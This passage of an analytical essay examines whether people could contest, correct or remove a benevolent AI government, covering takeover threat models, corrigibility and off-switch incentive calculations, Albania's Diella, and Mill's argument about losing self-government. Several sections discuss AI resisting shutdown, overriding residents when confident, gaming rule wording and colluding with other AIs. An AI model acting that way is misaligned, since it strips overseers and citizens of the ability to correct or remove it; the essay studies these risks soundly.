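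A few exceptions are enough to refute the claim that planning an economy must force a government to plan lives. India is a plausible exception because it held competitive elections for nearly all of the four decades up to 1991, while officials decided which large firms could open or expand. But its farms and most small businesses stayed private, so its economy wasn't fully planned. Chile's military government freed many markets in the 1970s while it imprisoned and killed its opponents. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which doesn't imply that free markets are enough for political freedom.

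The correlation could also arise because political freedom leads to economic freedom. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (2015) describes several ways this might happen. Rulers who face competition have a reason to adopt institutions that benefit everyone, and checks on their power make it harder for favoured groups to obtain privileges. Some events also changed both kinds of freedom at once. The collapse of communism brought both elections and markets to much of eastern Europe, and between 1980 and 2010 the world's average score on one index of democracy rose from 3 to 5.73 out of 10.

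All this evidence is about human governments. The Soviet government controlled where people worked because it needed their labour, and it silenced critics because it feared losing power. Its record is weak evidence about how a benevolent AI would behave if it needed nobody's labour and nobody could remove it.

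## Whether citizens could contest, correct or remove an AI government

Citizens may keep part of their political liberty under an AI ruler, but only if they can remove the ruler. Their liberty therefore depends largely on whether they could, in practice, remove a government much cleverer than themselves.

Suppose the city's founders had written into the charter a vote every four years on whether to keep the AI. The charter would provide only the vote. To use it, residents would also need to learn what the AI had been doing from a source other than the AI, be able to organise against it, and have someone honest count the ballots. If the AI lost, the police would have to obey the result, and somebody would have to know how to run the waterworks the next morning.

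Residents also need remedies short of dismissal. They may want to contest a single decision, such as a fine, or to correct the AI by changing its instructions. Both require less organisation than dismissal, but they still depend on someone who can make the AI comply.

### The balance of power

*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that nobody could make an AI government comply. It holds that liberal democracy has lasted because power is spread widely enough for others to stop anyone who tries to seize it. Suppose DARPA, the American military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to take over the country. The president can send soldiers to the data centres, but the AI can defeat them. Congress can order DARPA to hand over the system, but it is even less able than the president to enforce its orders. From then on, Americans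 have a democracy only if whoever controls the AI allows it. The outcome is the same whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

The post describes two ways people might keep their democracy. Progress might be slow, with many groups controlling AI at every stage and no new generation of AI strong enough to defeat all the copies of the last one. But the best models need supercomputers that few organisations can afford, and spreading such models widely would make them easier to misuse. Alternatively, the AI itself might refuse any order to violate people's liberties, perhaps because the law had forced its developers to train it that way in public. Democracy would then depend on the permission of a benevolent AI.

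One commenter on the post thinks this overstates the danger. Dozens of developers in rival countries are racing each other, which looks more like a messy contest than a monopoly. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but couldn't turn it into stable government. Nuclear weapons didn't lead to tyranny, though people might have predicted they would. People inside an organisation that tried to seize power might leak its plans, sabotage them or refuse to help. The commenter adds that an AI equal to a large team of geniuses would still depend on its host country for electricity and workers, and expects a "god-like" AI to arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

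Most of these objections rely on rulers needing other people. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, a general strike shut down the city, and he fled within a week. An AI that ran the power stations and the police with machines could survive a strike. So the commenter gives good reasons to doubt that an AI could seize a country overnight, but much weaker reasons to think that people could take back a city they had let it run for thirty years.

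The post makes a forecast, which leaves room for exceptions, and it doesn't claim that superintelligence must end democracy.

### Rost's six tests

Rost considers a much more modest arrangement than the one in the city. A superintelligence has authority over a limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep every other power, they can override or dissolve the AI's role, and its mandate ends unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, and then applies six tests to the arrangement.

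| Test | What it asks | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Has it a right to rule? | Citizens can't follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it answer for its work? | Overseers can't judge its work | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | It must accept limits it could escape | Technical progress, perhaps |
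| Non-domination | Can people contest its power? | The capability gap itself gives it unchecked power | New political theory |
| Limited scope | Does it keep to its job? | It does other jobs better too | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can society manage if it fails? | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

Rost finds structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, limited scope and resilience, which would persist however the system was built. He thinks better institutions could solve the problems of scope and resilience. For legitimacy and non-domination, he thinks philosophers would first have to work out what public justification and popular control mean when the ruler's mind is so far beyond its subjects'.

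An AI government with limited scope can gradually gain more power with the consent of elected officials. Suppose a city's AI starts out in charge of flood defences only, under an elected council. It does this well, so the council also puts it in charge of the drains, and later the roads. During an epidemic it closes the schools without authority, which saves hundreds of lives, and the council approves the closure afterwards. The AI then recommends that it also decide planning applications, because flooding depends on where people build, and the council agrees. After twenty years the council has little left to decide, even though nobody seized power and it agreed to each step.

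The European Union has a procedure against this kind of creep. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to member states, the European Commission must reconsider it. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposed law on collective action by workers, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, and it could have gone ahead. Rost concludes that a check which only requires a ruler to reconsider is weak, and gets weaker as the ruler's record improves.

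Rost's most original claim is that some of the checks would fail together. Suppose a government has three checks, each of which misses one abuse in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss only one abuse in a thousand, but if every abuse that gets past one also gets past the others, they will all miss one in ten. Today a central bank may explain itself badly but still have to answer to parliament. Rost argues that under a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all suffer at once, because each depends on people being able to evaluate what the AI does. He doesn't extend this to the other three tests, which fail for separate reasons.

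Rost classes accountability as a problem that technical progress might solve, though he admits that this may understate the difficulty. If better tools let overseers evaluate the AI's work, those tools should also help with legitimacy and non-domination, since all three depend on the ability to evaluate that work.

### How much do overseers need to understand?

Rost thinks theories of government have always presupposed "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. He supports this by showing that Rawls, Pettit and Raz each expect citizens to judge their rulers' reasons, interference or record. This is a good argument that citizens need to be able to judge their rulers, but it doesn't show that their minds need to be roughly comparable.

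Part of Rost's conclusion is also true by definition. He calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks necessarily fail under a radical gap. He still needs evidence that a superintelligence would create such a gap. He argues that it could distort the measures people use to judge it, which is a serious risk but not a certainty. Rost answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on the same six tests. This shows that he hasn't rigged the tests against every institution, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence would create a radical gap.

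Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 times 97 does. Some of what a government does is also easier to check than to do. Residents can check that the water is clean and that the trials take two weeks, but they can't check in the same way that closing the tram was right.

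Central banks show how much simple checks can achieve. Voters who could never set an interest rate themselves can still compare inflation with the bank's target. Legislators employ their own economists and can question the governor, and someone other than the governor chooses the successor. Legislators can also change the bank's goals. New Zealand's parliament added employment in 2018 and removed it in 2023.

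A constitutional court has no target against which to measure its performance, and most citizens can't tell whether it has read the constitution correctly. They rely on other lawyers, including judges on the same court who publish dissents. If enough people dislike a ruling, they can amend the constitution. The United States Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and in 1913 the states ratified an amendment that allowed one. Courts also have no army, so they depend on others to enforce their judgments.

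Citizens already control experts who know more than they do, because rival experts watch each other and because the experts don't command the police. A superintelligence would threaten the first of these safeguards, since no human would be a rival expert, though other AI systems might be. Who commands the police depends at first on what the city chooses to hand over. I think Rost has shown that people need some independent way to judge and restrain their rulers, but has assumed that only minds comparable to the rulers' could provide it.

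### Contesting a decision made by a computer

People have had trouble correcting computer programs far less intelligent than themselves. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme claimed about A$1.76 billion in false or unproven debts from more than 400,000 people who had received welfare. A computer took each person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If a student earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, the program counted A$1,000 of income in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have earned a wage while on benefits. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had gone out of business.

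Anyone who understood the method could see what was wrong with it, and members of a tribunal ruled against these debts from 2017 onwards. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government didn't appeal to a level where they would become public, so it could lose repeatedly and keep the scheme running. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful, and the scheme collapsed. A royal commission condemned it in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

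In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. It used a program to choose which claims to investigate, and for years the program counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials often refused to tell parents what they were accused of. Some parents had to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small mistake, and the highest administrative court upheld this harsh reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Voters could have removed its prime minister, Mark Rutte, in the election two months later, but he won and stayed in office.

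The two affairs are better evidence about appeals than about superintelligence, because the programs were crude, people had written the harsh rules, and a benevolent AI would be unlikely to repeat the Australian mistake. Both countries had courts, elections and a free press, yet it took years to stop an error that a careful accountant could have spotted quickly. A formal right of appeal did little for people who had to prove their innocence without seeing the evidence. Journalists, lawyers, judges and members of parliament whom the agencies didn't control eventually got the error corrected. The residents of the AI-run city would have no such people to turn to, because their AI also decides the court cases.

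### Albania's minister and the Emirates' adviser

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public contracts free of corruption. Critics asked who would control it. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes the French AI researcher and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who worried that people would treat the machine as perfect and conclude that "we cannot go against its decisions anyway".

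Diella is not legally a minister. According to the German broadcaster DW, the decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement, and the constitutional court rejected their case on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026).

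The court published its reasons in November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), it described Diella as a tool for processing data, with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. It held that AI cannot take over powers that the law gives to public officials, and that those officials remain responsible for how they use it. It also held that humans must oversee such a system and be able to suspend it if someone may have tampered with its data. The members of parliament still lost on procedure. The court found that the decrees concerned one person, the prime minister, and so didn't contain a general rule it could review. It also found that a group of members couldn't bring a dispute about powers that weren't their own. Two judges dissented, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin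 e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

Diella's work may soon become more important. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026), a government page, presents a new public purchasing system in which humans will still make the decisions. But in the speech printed on the same page, Rama says that Diella will supervise the technical requirements, price limits and evaluation of bids. If officials sign whatever Diella recommends, it will be an adviser in name only. A company that loses a contract would then need to know how Diella had scored its bid, and would need an official who could explain the score.

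Officials can also corrupt the process around a sound program. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built Diella. They suspect someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's contracts, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. The contract to develop Diella isn't among those under suspicion.

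In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

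The country's rulers can switch off this adviser whenever they like, but the people can't vote them out. The rulers choose which citizens may vote for half of the forty-member national council, which only advises, and most residents aren't citizens. An AI can therefore be removable without ordinary people having any political liberty, if only their rulers can remove it.

### Would a kind AI let people correct it?

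In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, and in November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even when it has a reason to resist. Almost any aim gives an AI such a reason, because it can't achieve the aim once it is switched off. For example, an AI that aims to provide everyone with a good clinic has a reason to resist shutdown so that it can keep running the clinics.

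Rost considers three ways a superintelligence might be open to correction. It might value being corrected, but only if its designers had already solved the problem of giving it the right values. It might be built so that it couldn't escape however clever it was, but nobody has shown how to do that. It might be too weak to escape, but then it wouldn't be the superintelligence in question. Rost leaves open the possibility that an AI would accept correction because it saw that trust helped it govern, though that reason would last only as long as it needed people's trust.

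Benevolence alone may not be enough to keep an AI government open to correction either. Computer scientists including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell have shown that a machine uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, since they may have information it lacks. But that reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain. Suppose closing a tram line does 10 units of good if the decision is right and 10 units of harm if it is wrong. Residents can veto the closure, and they judge correctly nine times out of ten, whether or not the AI is right.

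If the AI is 60 per cent sure that closing the line is right, acting alone is worth 2 units on average and allowing a veto is worth 5. If it is 99 per cent sure, acting alone is worth 9.8 and allowing a veto only 8.9. Writing p for the chance that the AI is right and r for the chance that the residents are, the values are:

acting alone = 10 × (2p − 1)

allowing a veto = 10 × (p + r − 1)

The veto is better only when r is greater than p, so an AI that is right more often than the residents would do them more good by ignoring them. This calculation leaves out any value in people deciding for themselves. If the AI counted that as worth one extra unit, the veto would again be better, by 9.9 to 9.8. The AI would therefore have to value self-government for its own sake, and enough to outweigh the benefit of overriding the residents.

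The residents have a different reason to want a veto. They can't observe p, so they have to rely on the AI's claim that it is 99 per cent sure and has good reason to be. An off switch is most valuable to them if the AI is less benevolent than it seems, but that is also when the AI is least likely to let them use it.

### Designs for an AI that people could dismiss

A removable AI ruler is at least conceivable, but keeping it removable may be hard. All the designs below need someone other than the AI to enforce the result. A city that wanted to remain able to remove its AI ruler would probably need human police and human vote-counters, even if machines did both jobs better.

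An AI government's mandate could lapse unless people renewed it. The Roman republic similarly limited its dictators to six months of emergency power. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then returned to private life. With an automatic end, opponents don't have to win a vote to remove the ruler, because the mandate also lapses if the council is deadlocked. However, Rost notes that the Roman system depended on other powerful people who could hold a dictator to his promise to step down, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. An AI might stay in power without breaking any promise. If nobody else had run the waterworks for twenty years, the council would renew the AI's mandate every time because the alternative was no water. Human crews could stay in practice by running the waterworks for a few weeks each year, but service would be worse during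 those weeks, and someone would eventually propose cancelling the exercise.

Giving the AI a narrow remit protects everything outside it and makes the AI easier to judge. Rost suggests confining it to areas where people can assess its results, such as flood defences. The city could hardly use that test for criminal trials, where nobody knows for certain who was guilty. A remit can also grow with everyone's consent, as the example of the drains and roads showed. An independent court could enforce the remit if its judges understood the AI's work well enough to notice when the AI had exceeded it.

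If people keep the power to amend the AI's rules, they can correct it without dismissing it. The residents could vote for a rule that the tram must stay open, just as Americans elected representatives who amended their constitution to allow an income tax. But a very capable AI might comply with almost any wording and still get its way, for example by running one tram a day at four in the morning. A benevolent AI wouldn't cheat like this, but it would probably advise the residents on how to word their amendments, and they might be unable to predict what a proposed rule would do without asking it.

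The city could also divide power between several AI systems, so that one drafted the budget, another audited it and a third heard appeals. Citizens would again have rival experts, like those they rely on to watch central banks and courts, and the city could keep working if one system failed. Rost studied a single AI for simplicity, and he thinks several with different aims might reduce both domination and the risk of collapse. This protection depends on the systems being different. Those that learned from the same data might make the same mistakes, and clever ones might cooperate because it served all their aims. When the budget AI and the auditor disagreed, residents would have to decide between two arguments they could only partly follow.

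AI advocates would help residents contest particular decisions. Each resident could have one that read her file, found the errors and argued her case. Even a simple advocate could have helped the Australian student by pointing out that she had no job when she claimed benefits. Against a superintelligent ruler, though, a simple advocate might be badly outmatched. An advocate as clever as the ruler could argue effectively against it, but the resident would have to wonder whether her advocate was honest with her. She could dismiss the advocate on her own, which she could not do with the ruler, and hire one from a rival firm. If the two advocates gave her opposite advice, she would still have to decide which to believe.

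## Whether people ruled well by machines would stay able to rule themselves

Suppose the residents keep a vote on the AI's future, human police to enforce the result and honest people to count the ballots. After forty years of good government, they might be unable to use these powers well. A woman who joined the city's last elected council at thirty would be seventy, and nobody much younger would have drawn up a public budget, chaired an angry meeting or talked a rival into a compromise. Long before computers, critics of benevolent despotism argued that people who never govern lose the ability to govern, however good their ruler is.

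### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), attacked the old saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He doubted that anyone could follow in detail the work of every official in every district in a twenty-four-hour day, as a good despot would have to. But he granted it for the sake of argument and imagined a man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of a passive people. A superintelligence would fit this description much better than any king.

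Mill then asks what sort of people would grow up under this ruler. Thinking is hard work, and he believes that all but a few people do it only when they expect to use the results. A resident who spends her evenings on the tram accounts can at most send the AI a suggestion, which it has probably already considered, so sooner or later she stops studying them. She also comes to care less about her city, because people grow attached to things by doing something for them, and she has nothing to do for it. Mill thinks that within a few generations people would care only about private comforts. He considers a good despotism worse than a bad one for an advanced country, because it weakens people's energies more. He thinks Augustus's mild rule left the Romans too tame to rebel against Tiberius.

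Mill admits that earning a living and running a household maintain some practical intelligence. Ruth would still learn a lot from running her restaurant, but she would lack practice in weighing interests other than her own. Mill valued jury service and parish offices because they give people that practice. A juror, for example, has to put aside his own preferences and apply a rule meant for everyone.

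Some modern evidence supports this part of the argument. The American political scientist John Gastil and his colleagues matched court records with voting records, and found that people who had seldom voted became somewhat more likely to vote after serving on a criminal jury that reached a verdict. Taking part in one public task seems to have led them to take part in another, though we can't tell from the records whether they voted wisely.

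Mill's historical evidence is much weaker. He relies on crude generalisations about "Oriental" peoples, and he overstates his case by calling the decline an inherent necessity of despotism. Franco ruled Spain for nearly forty years until he died in 1975, yet Spaniards held free elections in 1977 and approved a democratic constitution the next year. Mill could fairly answer that Franco was a bad despot, whose opponents had plenty of practice in organising against him, but that also means there are hardly any historical tests of a good despotism. The claim that people would probably lose the ability to govern themselves therefore rests mostly on Mill's psychological argument.

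### A guardian that people elect

In 1840, Tocqueville described a similar danger in *Democracy in America*. He feared a mild and orderly power that would look after people's pleasures, foresee their needs and spare them "all the care of thinking". It would resemble a parent, but it would keep its subjects in childhood for ever instead of preparing them for adulthood.

Unlike Mill's despot, Tocqueville's guardian could be elected. Citizens would leave their dependence just long enough to choose a master and then go back to it. This arrangement closely resembles rule by an AI that the residents can dismiss every four years. Tocqueville thought such elections were much better than none, but he doubted that people who had given up managing their own affairs could choose a government well.

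Tocqueville also thought that freedom might matter more in small things than in great ones, because small things come up every day. On this view, a city that gives its residents one big vote and leaves everything else to the AI has kept the less important freedom. If the AI instead handled defence and the courts while residents ran the parks, schools and trams, they would have less power over their fate but far more practice at governing themselves. Tocqueville's remedies included local assemblies, voluntary associations and a free press, all of which a benevolent AI could allow.

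### Losing leverage without losing ability

People can also lose influence while remaining as capable as ever. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Because a government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, it has reasons to educate its people and keep them reasonably content, and it can't be sure that its soldiers will fire on a crowd.

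AI would weaken each of these reasons. If machines do most of the work, the government can live on taxes from the companies that own them. Automated police don't refuse orders, and they may detect a protest before it starts. The law may also grow so complicated that people can't use it without an AI's help. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can afford to pay less attention to their citizens. (Norway has a great deal of oil and is very democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes its people.)

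This loss of leverage is different from the loss of ability that worried Mill. When machines take over the trams, the drivers can no longer stop the city by going on strike, but they understand politics as well as before. The residents could also own every power station in the city without knowing how to agree on what to do with them. Human police and public ownership might preserve people's leverage, but people keep the ability to govern themselves only by practising it.

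People may study less once their skills are no longer needed, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig feared. Kulveit and colleagues think South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their authoritarian governments had needed to educate their people. A government that didn't need educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools.

A benevolent AI wouldn't neglect residents when it stopped needing them, because it never served them out of need. The argument applies better to an AI adviser or administrator under human politicians, who would still hold office but depend less on the people who elected them. Kulveit and colleagues picture politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is. They call humanity's eventual disempowerment a substantial risk, not a certainty. Under an AI that couldn't be removed, residents' loss of leverage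 would matter most if the AI stopped being benevolent, because they would have nothing it needed that they could withhold.

### What experiments show about skills

Researchers have begun to test whether people do worse on their own after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that would give them any answer they asked for, and the others worked without it. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The table shows the results for those three problems, excluding people who failed basic checks.

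| Task | People counted | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably exaggerates the effect, because weak participants could pass the checks by copying the chatbot's answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing participants beforehand. The gap in solving shrank to six points, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had the chatbot. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference may partly reflect what sort of people they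 were.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Again, they may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

Other results are more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, randomly allowing some to use AI. Those students scored higher on a test they took without AI and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them.

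There is little evidence from working life. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at colonoscopies performed by nineteen experienced doctors. After AI became routine in their clinics, the share of colonoscopies done without it that found an adenoma, a type of bowel growth, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. However, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect this rate, and the doctors didn't become significantly worse at finding advanced growths.

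These findings are only weak evidence about citizenship. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after a session of about a quarter of an hour and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day, whereas Mill was writing about generations. Fraction problems also have right answers, while citizens have to decide what they care about and get along with people who disagree. None of these studies measured whether anyone voted, joined a campaign or went to a meeting, and no country has yet handed its government to an AI, so there is no direct evidence of how that would affect participation. The studies do make it more plausible that people given finished answers practise less than people given hints.

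Liu and colleagues paid participants the same whether or not they got the answers right, but most people without AI kept trying. This counts slightly against Mill, because it suggests that people will think for a while even when nothing depends on it.

### Would people hand over the decisions?

Most people don't seem eager to be ruled by machines. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which 25 per cent favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a 2020 experiment in Germany found that people considered AI decisions less legitimate than human ones, though they objected less when the AI only supported officials. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked 1,198 people about tax, welfare and bail decisions, and 49 per cent of answers favoured less AI in government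 while 19 per cent favoured more.

People may accept a smaller change more readily. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* also cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 per cent of respondents would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. Someone who accepts a quarter may later accept a half if the first step goes well. The respondents were imagining a government they had never lived under. Their grandchildren, who might grow up without late trams or wrongful arrests, could answer very differently.

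### Free time, small votes and better discussions

A defender of the AI can reply that it would give people more time for public life. Retired people, who have plenty of time, vote more than the young in many democracies. But time alone may not be enough. When the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, nearly everyone was out of work. Researchers who studied the village found that political clubs lost members and the library lent about half as many books as before, though it had stopped charging for them. The comparison is imperfect because the villagers were poor and anxious, unlike the city's residents, but few people needed anything from either group.

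Another reply extends Constant's point about how little one vote counts. Most citizens of large democracies never hold office, so an AI government would deprive them of little practice in governing. This is true of the average voter, but democracies also have a minority of councillors, school governors, union officials and campaigners, whom other citizens can join at short notice. This minority preserves the skills of government for everyone else. If the AI left them nothing to run, those skills could disappear within a lifetime.

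AI might also make people better at governing themselves. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published an experiment with a system named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted several group statements, predicted which would have the most support, collected criticisms and then wrote a revision. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and views within the groups tended to move closer together.

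This is useful, but it gives people practice in only part of politics. They stated their views and criticised a draft, while the machine took in everyone's views and worked out the compromise. Some people may also stay away. A German survey experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, an effect it called the "AI penalty".

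The political economist Andrew Hall has a more ambitious plan in *Building Political Superintelligence*. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools for citizens and governments, not a ruler. AI would first inform people about politics. Each person would then get an AI delegate to watch council meetings, claim benefits and suggest how to vote. Finally, new rules would make these delegates answer to their users and not to the companies that built them.

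Hall's own tests show that this is far off. Models in Japan steered left-wing voters towards the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website but few newspapers. When he had AI systems advise shareholders, small changes in the wording of a proposal reversed their advice. A group of AI agents that he asked to govern themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and achieved almost nothing. Hall, who discloses that he advises Meta and other companies, considers these problems solvable.

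Mill feared that people who took no part in government would lose the ability to govern themselves, and even a perfect AI delegate could have that effect. If it casts its owner's vote while she is asleep, she gets even less practice at making political decisions than she does now. She would have more to think about if it explained why the council wants to sell a park and what the neighbours think.

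### Would a benevolent AI hand decisions back?

If Mill is right that passivity is bad for people, a benevolent AI would know this and leave them some public business to run, just as a good teacher doesn't do students' homework for them. So Mill's argument can't show that a benevolent AI must leave people unfit to govern. It applies to an AI that cared about people's comfort but overlooked their character, which wouldn't be fully benevolent by Mill's standard.

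But the AI might decide that practice costs too much. Suppose it lets residents run the parks and schools, their mistakes cost $1 million a year, and residents without this experience would do $2 billion more damage if the AI broke down than residents who had it. As insurance, the practice is worth the money only if the chance of a breakdown is more than 1 in 2,000 each year. An AI that put the chance at one in a million would end the practice to save the money, unless it thought that helping to govern was good for people in itself, as Mill did. He counted the improvement of the people as the main element of good government.

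Mill described how a ruler could prepare people to replace him, though Mill had in mind societies he considered backward, and he used the idea to defend British rule in India. Chiu and Taylor reconstruct the stages in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011). The ruler first replaces orders with general laws, so that people have to use their own judgement. He encourages them to resist local bullies and to think about the whole country, then invites their representatives to advise him, and finally lets those representatives govern.

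Chiu and Taylor find Mill's account weakest on why any despot would prepare people to govern themselves. Mill hoped that rulers would strengthen their subjects to defeat rivals, and Kant expected competition between states to have the same effect. An AI with no rivals would have no motive except benevolence. It would also have to decide when the residents were ready. They would never govern as well as it did, so if it waited until they could, it would never hand over power.

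Suppose the AI does set up an elected council and lets the press criticise everything. Mill thought that a despot who did this would remove many of the evils of despotism, but that sooner or later the majority would want something the ruler opposed, such as keeping the tram. A despot who always gave way would no longer be a despot, and Mill expected one who refused to face a conflict he would eventually lose. The AI need not lose, so it could go on overruling the council whenever it liked. The residents would then hold their liberty "on sufferance", as Mill put it, and their council would only give them practice for political liberty.

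That practice could still keep people able to govern, as long as their mistakes had consequences. If residents knew that the AI would reverse any harmful decision, they could vote carelessly. The AI could promise to let all but the most dangerous mistakes stand, so that a council that overspent on parks would have to close some or raise taxes.

Practice in self-government would become political liberty only if the AI gave up the power to end it. Mill accepted temporary dictators who used their power to remove obstacles to freedom, and one of his examples was Solon, who reformed the laws of Athens in the early sixth century BC. According to Herodotus, Solon then went abroad for ten years so that the Athenians couldn't make him change the laws. An AI could hand control of the police to the residents and leave. But Peisistratus made himself tyrant of Athens within Solon's lifetime, and the residents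 would have to accept the risk that someone would seize power after the AI left.
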